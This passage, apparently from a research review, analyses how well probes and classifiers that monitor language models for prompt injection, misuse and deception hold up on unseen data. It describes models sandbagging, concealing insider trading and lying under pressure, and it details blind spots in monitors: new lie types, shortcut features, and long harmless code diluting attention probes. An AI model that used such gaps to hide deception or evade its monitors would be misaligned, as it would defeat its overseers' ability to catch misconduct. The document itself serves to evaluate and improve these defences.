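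The comparison with PromptGuard 2 may not be fair, because Fomin retrained the probe to leave out each dataset before testing on it, but used PromptGuard 2 as its developers released it. If PromptGuard 2's training data included some of the test prompts, its results would overstate its accuracy on unseen data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) checks for this kind of overlap in prompt injection detectors. A leave-one-dataset-out test requires access to the training data and the ability to retrain the detector.

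### How much a detector can gain by recognising the source

Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A detector can label examples from those 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. This is the same shortcut as recognising the scenario, but at the level of whole datasets.

The sizes of the datasets and their malicious shares determine how accurate this shortcut alone could make a detector. Under random folds, a detector that identified each prompt's dataset perfectly and used only that dataset's malicious share as its score would have an AUROC of about 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, it would get 90% of its verdicts right, which is more than the real probe's 81.8% on left-out datasets. On a left-out dataset, it would have no basis for a score.

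A prompt's activations can reveal which dataset it came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the source from the same activations the probe uses, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of mostly zero values, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Leinonen and colleagues found the same in heart recordings, where a classifier named the source with 97% accuracy, against 42% for always guessing the largest one. Any developer who pools datasets can easily run this check, but it shows only that a probe could use the source as a shortcut, not that it does.

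To test whether the probe relies on the shortcut, Fomin trained a version on the sparse features, then retrained it leaving out each dataset in turn. A feature's retention is the smallest value of w₋d / w over all datasets, where w is the feature's weight with all the data and w₋d is its weight without dataset d. Retention is near 1 if the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and low if the weight depends on one particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had retention below 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

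Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Other features seem to carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the gap may exist simply because attacks from a new source are unlike those in training, so even a probe with no shortcuts would miss them. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, where the source alone doesn't determine the label, the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points.

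If shortcuts were most of the problem, methods that suppress them should help. Fomin tried seven remedies, mostly standard ones. The table gives the change in the average result on left-out datasets, in points:

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the probe so that its internal features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
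| Weight each prompt by 1 / (size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / √(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the 8-point gap. The balancing remedy could hardly have helped, because the original probe already used a form of it. Fomin found no settings for the first remedy that both raised accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds.

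The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the loss shows that the directions which identify the dataset also help to identify attacks. The remedy mostly moved errors from one dataset to another. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

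Researchers in computer vision have had similar trouble. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new domains on seven image datasets, using the same network and the same search for settings for each. No method improved average accuracy over ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

### Choosing the layer by the left-out score

A leave-one-dataset-out result is subject to the same selection bias as any other test score. For each model, Fomin used average accuracy on the left-out datasets to choose the layer and prompt position at which the probe reads activations, then reported results on the same datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main results use layer 31 as a default, although layer 27 was slightly more accurate (82.3% against 81.8%).

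The published accuracies for seven combinations of layer and position let a reader repeat the choice for each dataset using only the other 16. For 16 of the 17 datasets, the best combination is still layer 27, read at the end of the user's message. Without LLMail, the best is layer 31, read at the very end of the prompt, where the probe catches only 29% of LLMail's attacks instead of 84%. Overall accuracy would then be about 77% rather than 82.3%, though this is approximate because the probes used to make the choice for LLMail were trained on LLMail. The whole advantage of layer 27 came from LLMail, and a developer who had never seen that dataset would have chosen differently. The true gaps for the four models are probably somewhat larger than the reported ones.

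Leinonen and colleagues suggest a nested version of the test, which leaves out a second source to choose the settings. With 17 datasets there are 136 pairs to leave out, so each combination of layer and position needs 136 extra training runs. Fomin reports that a logistic regression run takes minutes.

Left-out domains are needed for measuring the result, but they may not be the best guide for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training reached 67.0% accuracy on new domains when they chose settings using held-out examples from the training domains, and 63.8% when they used left-out domains. Most of the gap comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits. On the other six datasets, the gap averages 0.8 points.

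The result also depends on what the developer counts as a separate source. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of direct requests for harmful content. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of such requests when one dataset was left out of training and the other was kept in, but 44.6% when both were left out. The first figure is more relevant to an operator who expects familiar kinds of request in a new format, and the second to an operator who expects kinds that are missing from the training data. Adding a near-copy of an existing dataset to the collection would raise the average without improving the detector.

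Fomin acknowledges this dependence. If the datasets were built by similar methods, the test understates how much accuracy will drop in deployment. If they are unlike real traffic, it can overstate or understate the drop. The test also doesn't measure how well the detector handles attackers who adapt to it.

### What 17 sources can show about the next one

Fomin reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC of 0.912. The interval is this narrow because the method treats all 105,034 prompts as independent. It therefore applies only to more prompts from the same 17 datasets, tested with the same 17 probes. A developer who wants to estimate accuracy on a new source has only 17 observations, one per dataset.

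The 17 accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B have a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. The standard error of the mean is 16.4 / √17, or 4.0 points. Multiplying the standard error by 2.12, the t-value for 17 observations, gives a 95% interval of 72% to 89% for average accuracy on new sources.

As with repeated runs of the same scenarios, more prompts from the same datasets would hardly narrow the interval. The sampling error is about 0.4 points for a dataset of 10,000 prompts and only 2.5 points for HarmBench, which has 400, so nearly all of the 16.4 points is real variation between sources. Halving the interval would take about four times as many datasets, or 68.

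The clustered standard error gives the same answer for accuracy over all prompts, which gives large datasets more weight. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error on the 81.8% accuracy would be 0.2 percentage points. Treating each dataset as one cluster raises the margin to about 9 points. With this clustering, the 105,034 prompts are as informative as about 86 independent ones.

A comparable interval for the AUROC can't be calculated from the published figures, because a dataset with only one kind of prompt has no AUROC of its own. Across the six mixed datasets, the AUROC ranges from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, so an interval based on sources would certainly be much wider than 0.004.

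Averaging the 17 accuracies is itself questionable, because they mix detection rates, shares of harmless prompts passed and overall accuracy. Some of the spread comes from that mixture. Separating them leaves even fewer observations:

| Quantity | Datasets | Mean | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 6, all malicious | 73% | 51% to 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 5, all harmless | 6.5% | 0% to 15% |

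The formula puts the lower end of the second interval below zero, which suggests that five observations are too few for the formula. Still, it is clear enough that this probe might catch anywhere from half to nearly all of the attacks from an average new source.

An operator usually faces one particular new source, and accuracy on a single source is more uncertain than the average across sources. If the next dataset is exchangeable with the 17, its accuracy is equally likely to take any rank among the 18. It then has a 16 in 18 (89%) chance of falling between the lowest accuracy of the 17, 42.8% on HarmBench, and the highest, 99.6%. The chance that it falls below HarmBench is 1 in 18.

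Even this wide range assumes exchangeability, which is the meta-distribution assumption again. The 17 datasets are those somebody thought worth publishing. Traffic in a particular company's product might be easier to classify than any of them, or it might contain long documents and tool calls that rarely appear in them.

The small number of sources also limits comparisons between detectors. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares two detectors by training on one dataset and testing on another, in 12 combinations. The proposed detector was more accurate in eight of the 12, with an average advantage of 1.6 points. If the detectors were equally good and the 12 results were independent, one or the other would still be more accurate in at least eight about 39% of the time. The results are not independent, because the same few datasets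 are reused across the combinations.

### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The most promising attempt to improve accuracy on left-out datasets changes the text the language model reads. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) appends a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that the user's answer stays the same. The idea is that a model about to classify an input will represent it in a way that makes the classification easy to read.

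The evaluation used three language models and 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. Some attack datasets have no harmless prompts, so an AUROC can't be computed from them alone. The evaluation therefore compared the left-out attacks with one shared pool of harmless prompts. With this setup, a probe can score well by detecting that the attacks are formatted differently from the pool.

The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already about 94%. AUROC improved in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, for example, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 80.9% to 91.1%.

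David and Fomin support this with a sign test on the 27 combinations, which treats them as independent even though each of the nine datasets appears three times. They acknowledge that a test on a single model has little power with only nine datasets. It is safer to average each dataset's gain over the three models first, so that each dataset counts once. The average gain is then positive on all nine datasets. If the instruction made no difference, all nine would have the same sign about once in 256 times. The mean gain is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.2. The improvement therefore looks real for datasets of this kind, though its size is uncertain.

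On Llama and Gemma, an instruction to sort the input into classes "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, improved the AUROC about as much as the malicious/benign instruction did. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the malicious/benign instruction raised the average detection rate on Llama from 31% to 51%, while the A/B version lowered it to about 22%. An operator who compared the two instructions only by AUROC would miss this difference.

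Some of the gain may come from adding any text at all, so David and Fomin also compared their classification instructions with a neutral one that only asks the model to read the message carefully. The classification instructions did better in 38 of 52 comparisons, a modest advantage. The neutral instruction's average effect was close to zero, but its effects were erratic. On Llama, it raised the AUROC for HarmBench by 7.5 points and lowered it for Mosscap by 19.4. All 13 datasets consist of chat prompts, so whether the classification instructions help with tool calls or long agent transcripts is untested.

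## Does a detector of deception recognise kinds it was not trained on?

Leaving a dataset out of training tests a detector on a familiar danger from a new source, but a detector of deception may also face kinds of deception it was not trained on. For example, a probe trained on models that state false facts may later have to catch a model that hides an illegal trade or fails a test on purpose. Researchers check whether a detector can do this by training it on some kinds of deception and measuring its accuracy on others.

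### Simple lies in training, strategic ones in the test

The most encouraging result comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who used two training sets that are easy to produce. One contains responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. The other uses contrasting instructions, a method that *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. A model processes the same factual statement twice, once after being told to act as an honest person and once after being told to act as a deceptive one. Since only the instruction differs, the probe can separate the two cases only by how the instruction changed the activations.

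In the tests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). These scenarios were much less artificial than the training data. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

That threshold accounts for false alarms only in conversations unrelated to deception. It doesn't show how often the probe flags honest answers in situations that tempt a model to deceive, such as when a trading agent admits to its manager that it used an insider tip. A probe that reacted to any talk of insider trading would easily pass the chat test.

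The AUROC does cover those honest answers, but it limits their false-alarm rate only loosely. Whenever the probe misses a deceptive response and flags an honest one, it has ranked that pair wrongly. If d is the detection rate and f the share of honest responses above the threshold, such pairs make up f(1 − d) of all pairs. That cannot exceed 1 − AUROC, the share of all pairs ranked wrongly. Therefore

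f ≤ (1 − AUROC) / (1 − d).

At a detection rate of 95%, an AUROC of 0.999 means that the false positive rate f is at most 2%, but with an AUROC of 0.96 it could be as high as 80%. The actual rate may be far lower, but it can't be determined from the detection rate and AUROC alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

The same training data gave much worse results on smaller models. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the roleplaying dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues used the contrasting instructions with Gemma 2 9B and measured an average of 0.689 over ten datasets. The probe also flagged many harmless passages of fiction.

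An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes within a single dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. It is unclear why the 70-billion-parameter model did so much better, because the studies differ in model, layer and test responses.

### Training on half the kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on far more varied data, working partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They built 12 settings that lead openly available models to lie, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They first asked each question neutrally, to record what the model believed, and then asked it again under pressure. If the two answers conflicted, GPT-5, given full information about the case, reviewed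 the second as a possible lie.

In one setting, a model playing a spokesperson denies a fact it states correctly elsewhere. In another, a chess model finds the right move when it has no reason to hide its skill, but picks a worse one when the prompt says it will be deleted for playing too well. In a third, examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. The model then chooses a wrong answer marked with a star and invents a justification that doesn't mention the star. Other settings involve sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) or roleplay.

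Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. Each training run used about 5,000 examples covering half the lie types, with equal numbers of lies and truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. After training, a randomly chosen lie therefore scored below a randomly chosen truth about 5% of the time for familiar types and 25% to 30% for new ones. More training didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Combining more datasets didn't help with new types either.

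Detectors that did transfer worked on kinds of deception that superficially resembled their training data. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Training on a setting where models deny an ability involving ASCII text helped with the chess setting, where models also hide what they can do. But training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay, and detectors trained on other types of deception almost never recognised sandbagging.

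The measured accuracy on "new" types therefore depends on how the researchers divide the settings. The test is fairly easy if the ASCII setting is in the training half and chess is in the test half, but much harder if both are in the test half. There are 924 ways to choose six of the 12 settings for training. Repeating the experiment over all of them would show how much the split matters, but it would add no new kinds of lie because every split uses the same 12 settings.

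Fine-tuned models did barely better on the new types of deception than a model that was only prompted. When Hopkins and colleagues prompted the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about their own conduct.

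The figure for Qwen3-235B may be somewhat too high. GPT-5, another large language model, assigned the labels using a written definition of lying, and two models that classify lies in similar ways would agree even where a person might not. Hopkins and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning helps a model this large, partly because its score with prompting alone left so little room to improve.

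They suggest some of the failure comes from asking a model about something it can't observe. A model that follows a star may have no information that the star influenced its answer when it later writes its explanation. Fine-tuning would then teach it to recognise the format of the star questions, because it has no access to the fact the label refers to. They didn't test this idea by examining the models' internals. Their experiments also covered only one resource-efficient form of fine-tuning and only constructed settings, with no deception from real use.

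### Rankings that reverse

Some detectors do worse than chance on new kinds of lie. Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, collects lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. On this benchmark, detectors often failed when moved from one kind of lie to another, especially when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several kinds of probe on four parts of the benchmark, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the results for a logistic regression probe placed about two thirds of the way through the model. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on half the examples from a setting and tested on the other half.

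| The lie | AUROC, training data from elsewhere | Detection rate, threshold 0.5 | AUROC, training data from the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming something false about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about hazardous science | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

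The last column isn't a perfectly fair comparison, because that probe reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. Still, its result shows that the activations contain information the first probe doesn't use. More elaborate probes did no better on new settings. Averaged over all four settings and two depths, every method trained on other data had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.48.

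An AUROC of 0.13 means that the honest answer gets the higher score in 87% of pairs. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87, but the developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that this was necessary. The reversal would also ruin the detector on the first kind.

The third row also shows that a detection rate can mislead by itself. The probe caught 76% of the lies, but its AUROC was 0.31, so it must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers. This follows because the correctly ranked pairs include every pair of a flagged lie and an unflagged honest answer, so the AUROC must be at least d(1 − f), where d is the share of lies flagged and f is the share of honest answers flagged.

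*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also reports reversals in the Gemma 3 family. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed false answers had an AUROC of 1.00 on new examples of the same kind, 0.46 on roleplayed deception and 0.15 on answers that contradict the model's own belief. Training on roleplay worked better, but not consistently. The roleplay probe scored 0.85 on contradicted beliefs in the 4-billion-parameter model and only 0.22 in the 27-billion one. Retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the target kind of deception did not improve results on average.

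These results vary so much that an average over a few kinds of lie is a poor guide to how the detector will do on the next kind. The four values in the table's second column have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The usual 95% interval for the average over all such kinds runs from about 0 to 0.95, which excludes almost no possible values. As with left-out datasets, only testing more kinds can narrow the interval.

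### Gains that depend on test labels

Several studies report ways to improve transfer. The improvement an operator can expect depends on whether the researchers used labels from the test behaviours to make their choices, because an operator has no such labels for a kind of deception nobody has seen yet.

Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception from a psychological classification, including concealment, exaggeration, bluffing and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. Using the best probe for each of the ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. But they chose that probe by running all of them on the dataset and taking the one that scored highest, so the choice used the test labels.

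The revised version of the study, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, separates the two effects. The best single probe for all ten datasets improved AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 for the matched probes, so less than a third of the gain remains when one probe is used for every dataset. Even that probe was chosen with a little information about the test behaviours. In the first version, the choice used 50 labelled examples from each of three test datasets, which were then excluded from the evaluation.

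Part of the other two thirds may be luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 7 points. With that error, the best of 16 equally good probes with independent errors would score about 13 points too high. The actual excess is smaller because the real probes often give similar scores and most of the datasets are larger. Luck can't explain the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697 on a dataset of lies told under pressure about known facts.

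Experiments on synthetic data in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggest that the full gain is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance. Operators worried about one particular threat may know the type. Others could run all 16 probes and raise an alert when any of them fires, but the false alarms would add up. If each probe independently flagged 1% of harmless responses, about 15% would raise at least one alarm, though the share would be lower if the probes tended to flag the same responses.

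Yoo and Skapars tried to keep only the parts of the activations that carry over to new behaviour. They computed principal components, which are directions in the activations ordered by how much the training examples vary along them. From the first 100, they added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples of the target behaviour. They still fitted the probe's weights only to the roleplaying data. With about 15 components, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

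Yoo and Skapars measured these results on target examples that the search had not used, which avoids the usual inflation from testing on the same examples. However, the method needs labelled examples of the target behaviour, so they treat it as an upper bound. It shows that some probe transfers well, but doesn't give the operator a way to find it.

Their second method uses no target labels. For each component, a language model reads the training examples with the highest and lowest values, describes how they differ and rates how well that difference should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top score in two separate runs. AUROC rose to 0.881 on the insider-trading test, 78% of the way to the upper bound, and to 0.662 on sandbagging, 25% of the way.

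This is the strongest evidence of the three for an improvement that an operator could obtain, but it consists of two informative tests on one model. Test labels may also have indirectly influenced the choice of layer. Yoo and Skapars read the activations at layer 15 because an earlier study had found the best cross-domain accuracy there, and that study may have used some of the same target datasets.

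Kumar asked the 27-billion-parameter model to respond in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a small child, which reduced the average AUROC of an ordinary probe to 0.485. When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the new probe reached 0.983 on the other four.

Kumar also selected a different layer for the second experiment, and that change seems to account for most of the recovery. An ordinary probe at the new layer already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with an average of 0.485 at the old layer, a gain of about 44 points. The varied training data seems to account for about 6 more. If Kumar used examples in the unseen styles to choose the layer, some of the 44 points would depend on test labels. The 6 points are a fairer estimate of what variety adds, because they come from comparing two probes at the same layer.

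Even then, the experiment varies only the style. All the lies are deliberately false answers to factual questions, given on instruction, so the experiment does not show whether varied styles would help a probe recognise sandbagging or concealment.

### A high AUROC with few catches

All these studies summarise their results mainly by AUROC, which can be high even when a detector misses most deception at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 18.9% of deceptive trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task) at a 1% false-alarm rate. The test contained 37 deceptive trajectories and 295 harmless ones, which make 10,915 pairs. The AUROC implies that the probe scored the harmless trajectory higher in about 229 of these pairs. At the 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 30 of the 37 deceptive trajectories. If just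 seven harmless trajectories scored above all 30, that would account for only 210 of the misranked pairs.

The small numbers also make the detection rate imprecise. Catching 7 of 37 gives an exact 95% interval of 8% to 35%. At a 5% false-alarm rate the probe caught all 37, so its usefulness depends heavily on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate.

That tolerance is hard to judge here, because *AgentDecept* measures false alarms per neutral turn but detection per trajectory. Trajectories average 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless trajectories. But given the AUROC, the earlier formula shows that at most 0.021/0.811, or 2.6%, of them can be above that threshold. Either the false alarms must bunch together in a few trajectories, or the neutral turns used for calibration must differ from those in the test.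 At the 5% setting there are no missed cases, so the formula gives no limit, and the share of harmless trajectories flagged could be large.

The test also provides little evidence about other forms of deception. *AgentDecept* covers concealment (leaving out a material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording), but a combined test of all three forms had only 39 deceptive trajectories, two more than the test of falsification alone. The probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts, so they couldn't use information that existed only in the activations of the agent that wrote the report.

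### Which examples count as deception?

*AgentDecept* calls a report deceptive if it materially misleads the user about what the agent saw or did, whatever the agent's intent. A language model judges this from the execution record, with three votes per trajectory. This standard suits an operator who wants accurate reports, but it is not enough for detecting a model that deliberately misleads its developers to reach a goal of its own. Smith and colleagues have this second case in mind, and they identify three reasons why examples of it are hard to label.

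First, a response can mislead without being strategic. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has worked before, with no idea of what its owner believes. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name. To tell a reflex from a plan, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too. A test set that mixes reflexes and plans may give confusing results, since the two may have nothing in common inside the model.

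The second difficulty is that a model that says false things may be roleplaying. A prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure that Hopkins and colleagues also used, casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come from real use, the newer and larger ones mostly answered that they were not. Gemini often guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher. Someone writing fiction says false things without trying to deceive anyone, so a detector of deceptive intent might be right not to flag these transcripts.

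Third, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Yet after a MASK prompt, a simple request to stop roleplaying nearly always brought back the model's usual identity. If the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, its claim to be Qwen is an honest mistake, but a label based on what it said in another context would count the claim as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues compare answers across contexts, and they acknowledge that some of their roleplay labels may be wrong for this reason.

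Smith and colleagues examine five ways round these difficulties and find all of them useful but incomplete:

| Workaround | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Detect any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that never appears in the reasoning gets the label "honest", and the detector may learn only to spot written plans |
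| Train a known belief into a model | The training sometimes fails to implant the belief, and checking it raises the same questions as for any other model |
| Study deception as it occurs in realistic tasks | There are more possible explanations for each case, and current models may never deceive strategically there |
| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises | It may well work, but nobody can confirm it without reliable examples of strategic deception |

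The last row bears most directly on the results above. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes generalised from simple lies to insider trading. But Smith and colleagues doubt that the insider-trading scenario is a clear case of strategic deception, because the model is playing a trading bot with an elaborate invented persona. A high AUROC there is evidence that the probe transfers to that scenario. How strongly it supports transfer to a model with deceptive aims of its own depends on whether the model's responses in the scenario should be labelled as strategic deception. More test data of the same kind would not settle that.

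### How wrong labels change the measured accuracy

Even researchers who have settled on a definition will mislabel some examples. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled examples using simple signals, such as whether a model's answer moved towards the user's opinion. But a hint sometimes changes an answer at random, and their rule counted every random move towards the user as sycophancy. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate examples with full information, it changed about 25% of the labels. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently because it seems to be its own.

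These are only the labels that the review changed, and it is unknown how many others are still wrong. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts with one human annotator's in seven categories, most of which had ten examples. The two agreed on 53 of 65 examples, including all ten for sycophancy but only six of ten for games. This suggests that a substantial number of labels are disputed, although either judge may have been wrong.

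The effect of wrong labels on a measured detection rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones. If 20% of the examples labelled "deceptive" are in fact honest, the measured detection rate is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 1% = 76.2%.

The detector appears to miss almost a quarter of the deceptive responses when it actually misses one in twenty. Labelling deceptive responses as honest distorts the false-alarm rate even more. If only 1% of the "honest" examples are deceptive, the measured false-alarm rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 95%, or 1.94%, nearly double the true rate of 1%. A test set therefore needs almost no deceptive responses among its "honest" examples to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

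AUROC also moves towards chance. If a share η of the "deceptive" examples are honest and a share ε of the "honest" ones are deceptive, and the errors are random, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − η − ε)(true AUROC − 0.5).

With η at 20% and ε at zero, a perfect detector would score 0.90. Hopkins and colleagues measured 0.95 on the lie types they trained on, so the labels for those types can't have had that many random errors unless the detector had also learned to predict the errors. Label noise could explain the drop to 0.70–0.75 on other types only if their labels were much worse than those for the trained types.

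Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is, if it learns the rule that produced them. Kumar labelled answers "deceptive" whenever the prompt had told the model to lie, but the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of those cases. For the 27-billion-parameter model the share was 38%, so a probe that responded only to false answers would have had a measured AUROC of at most about 0.81. Kumar's probe measured 1.00 and separated the correct answers labelled "deceptive" from the honest group as well as it separated the false ones, because it had learned to recognise the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeyed.

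The 38% is approximate because Kumar checked for correct answers only by searching for the expected words. One response correctly placed the musical *South Pacific* in World War II but was counted as a lie because the answer key said "WWII".

The same reasoning limits the calculation that gave 76.2%, which assumes that the detector flags 1% of the mislabelled honest answers, as it does other honest answers. But the mislabelled answers come from the same high-pressure scenarios as the lies and may resemble them closely. If the detector flagged half of them, the measured detection rate would be 86%. If it flagged 95%, as it would if it were responding to the scenario rather than to lying, the measured rate would be 95% and the label errors would not affect it.

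A developer can check a sample of the labels by hand and correct the measured detection rate for labelling errors, but the sample has to be large. Suppose an audit of 100 "deceptive" examples finds 20 honest ones. The exact 95% interval for the true share of honest examples is 13% to 29%. If the measured detection rate is 76.2% and the false-alarm rate on the mislabelled examples is 1%, the corrected detection rate is 87% at the lower end of that interval and 107% at the upper end, so the audit is consistent with a perfect detector. Checking 1,000 examples and finding 200 honest ones would narrow the range to about 92% to 98%, before counting any uncertainty in the 76.2%.

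## What happens when deployed inputs differ from the test set, and can the estimate be reweighted?

Malicious requests are easier to label than deception, so developers of misuse detectors can build test sets that differ from the training data in chosen ways and measure how far accuracy falls. If they also know how common each kind of input will be in the deployment, they can sometimes correct an old estimate by weighting the test examples to match. This only works for kinds of input that the test set contains.

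### Probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on validation data and measured the results on nine groups of test data, each different from the training and validation data. For example, the harmless training traffic came from one Google product, and the harmless validation and test traffic came from another. The test prompts from that second product were all about coding, while the validation prompts excluded it. Tuning the thresholds on data similar to the test data would have made the probes look better than they would be on unfamiliar traffic.

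The largest difference was in length. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads), while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. To make a long attack, Kramár and colleagues placed a malicious request before, after or between the contents of several code repositories. They discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their malicious requests also appeared in the short training prompts, which left 436. The published miss rates are consistent with a test on 231 of those.

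They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data,

loss = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, where they consider an occasional mistake acceptable. The validation data contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the loss comes down to (50f + 5m)/55, with f for the false-alarm rate and m for the miss rate. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms saves more than ten points of missed attacks.

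The table shows five of the 16 detectors they compared. "Multi-turn" attacks are conversations that start innocently and become malicious after several messages.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless short coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
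| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

All five detectors miss between 8.5% and 10% of short attacks, so a test on short prompts would hardly distinguish them. On long prompts, one misses nearly all attacks and another flags nearly every prompt.

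The attention probe fails on long inputs because it gives each token a value and a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the values. Suppose a malicious request of 100 tokens is surrounded by harmless code, and each token in the request has 1,000 times the weight of a token in the code. If the code has 900 tokens, the request gets 99% of the total weight. If the code has 900,000 tokens, the request gets 10%, and the code determines most of the score.

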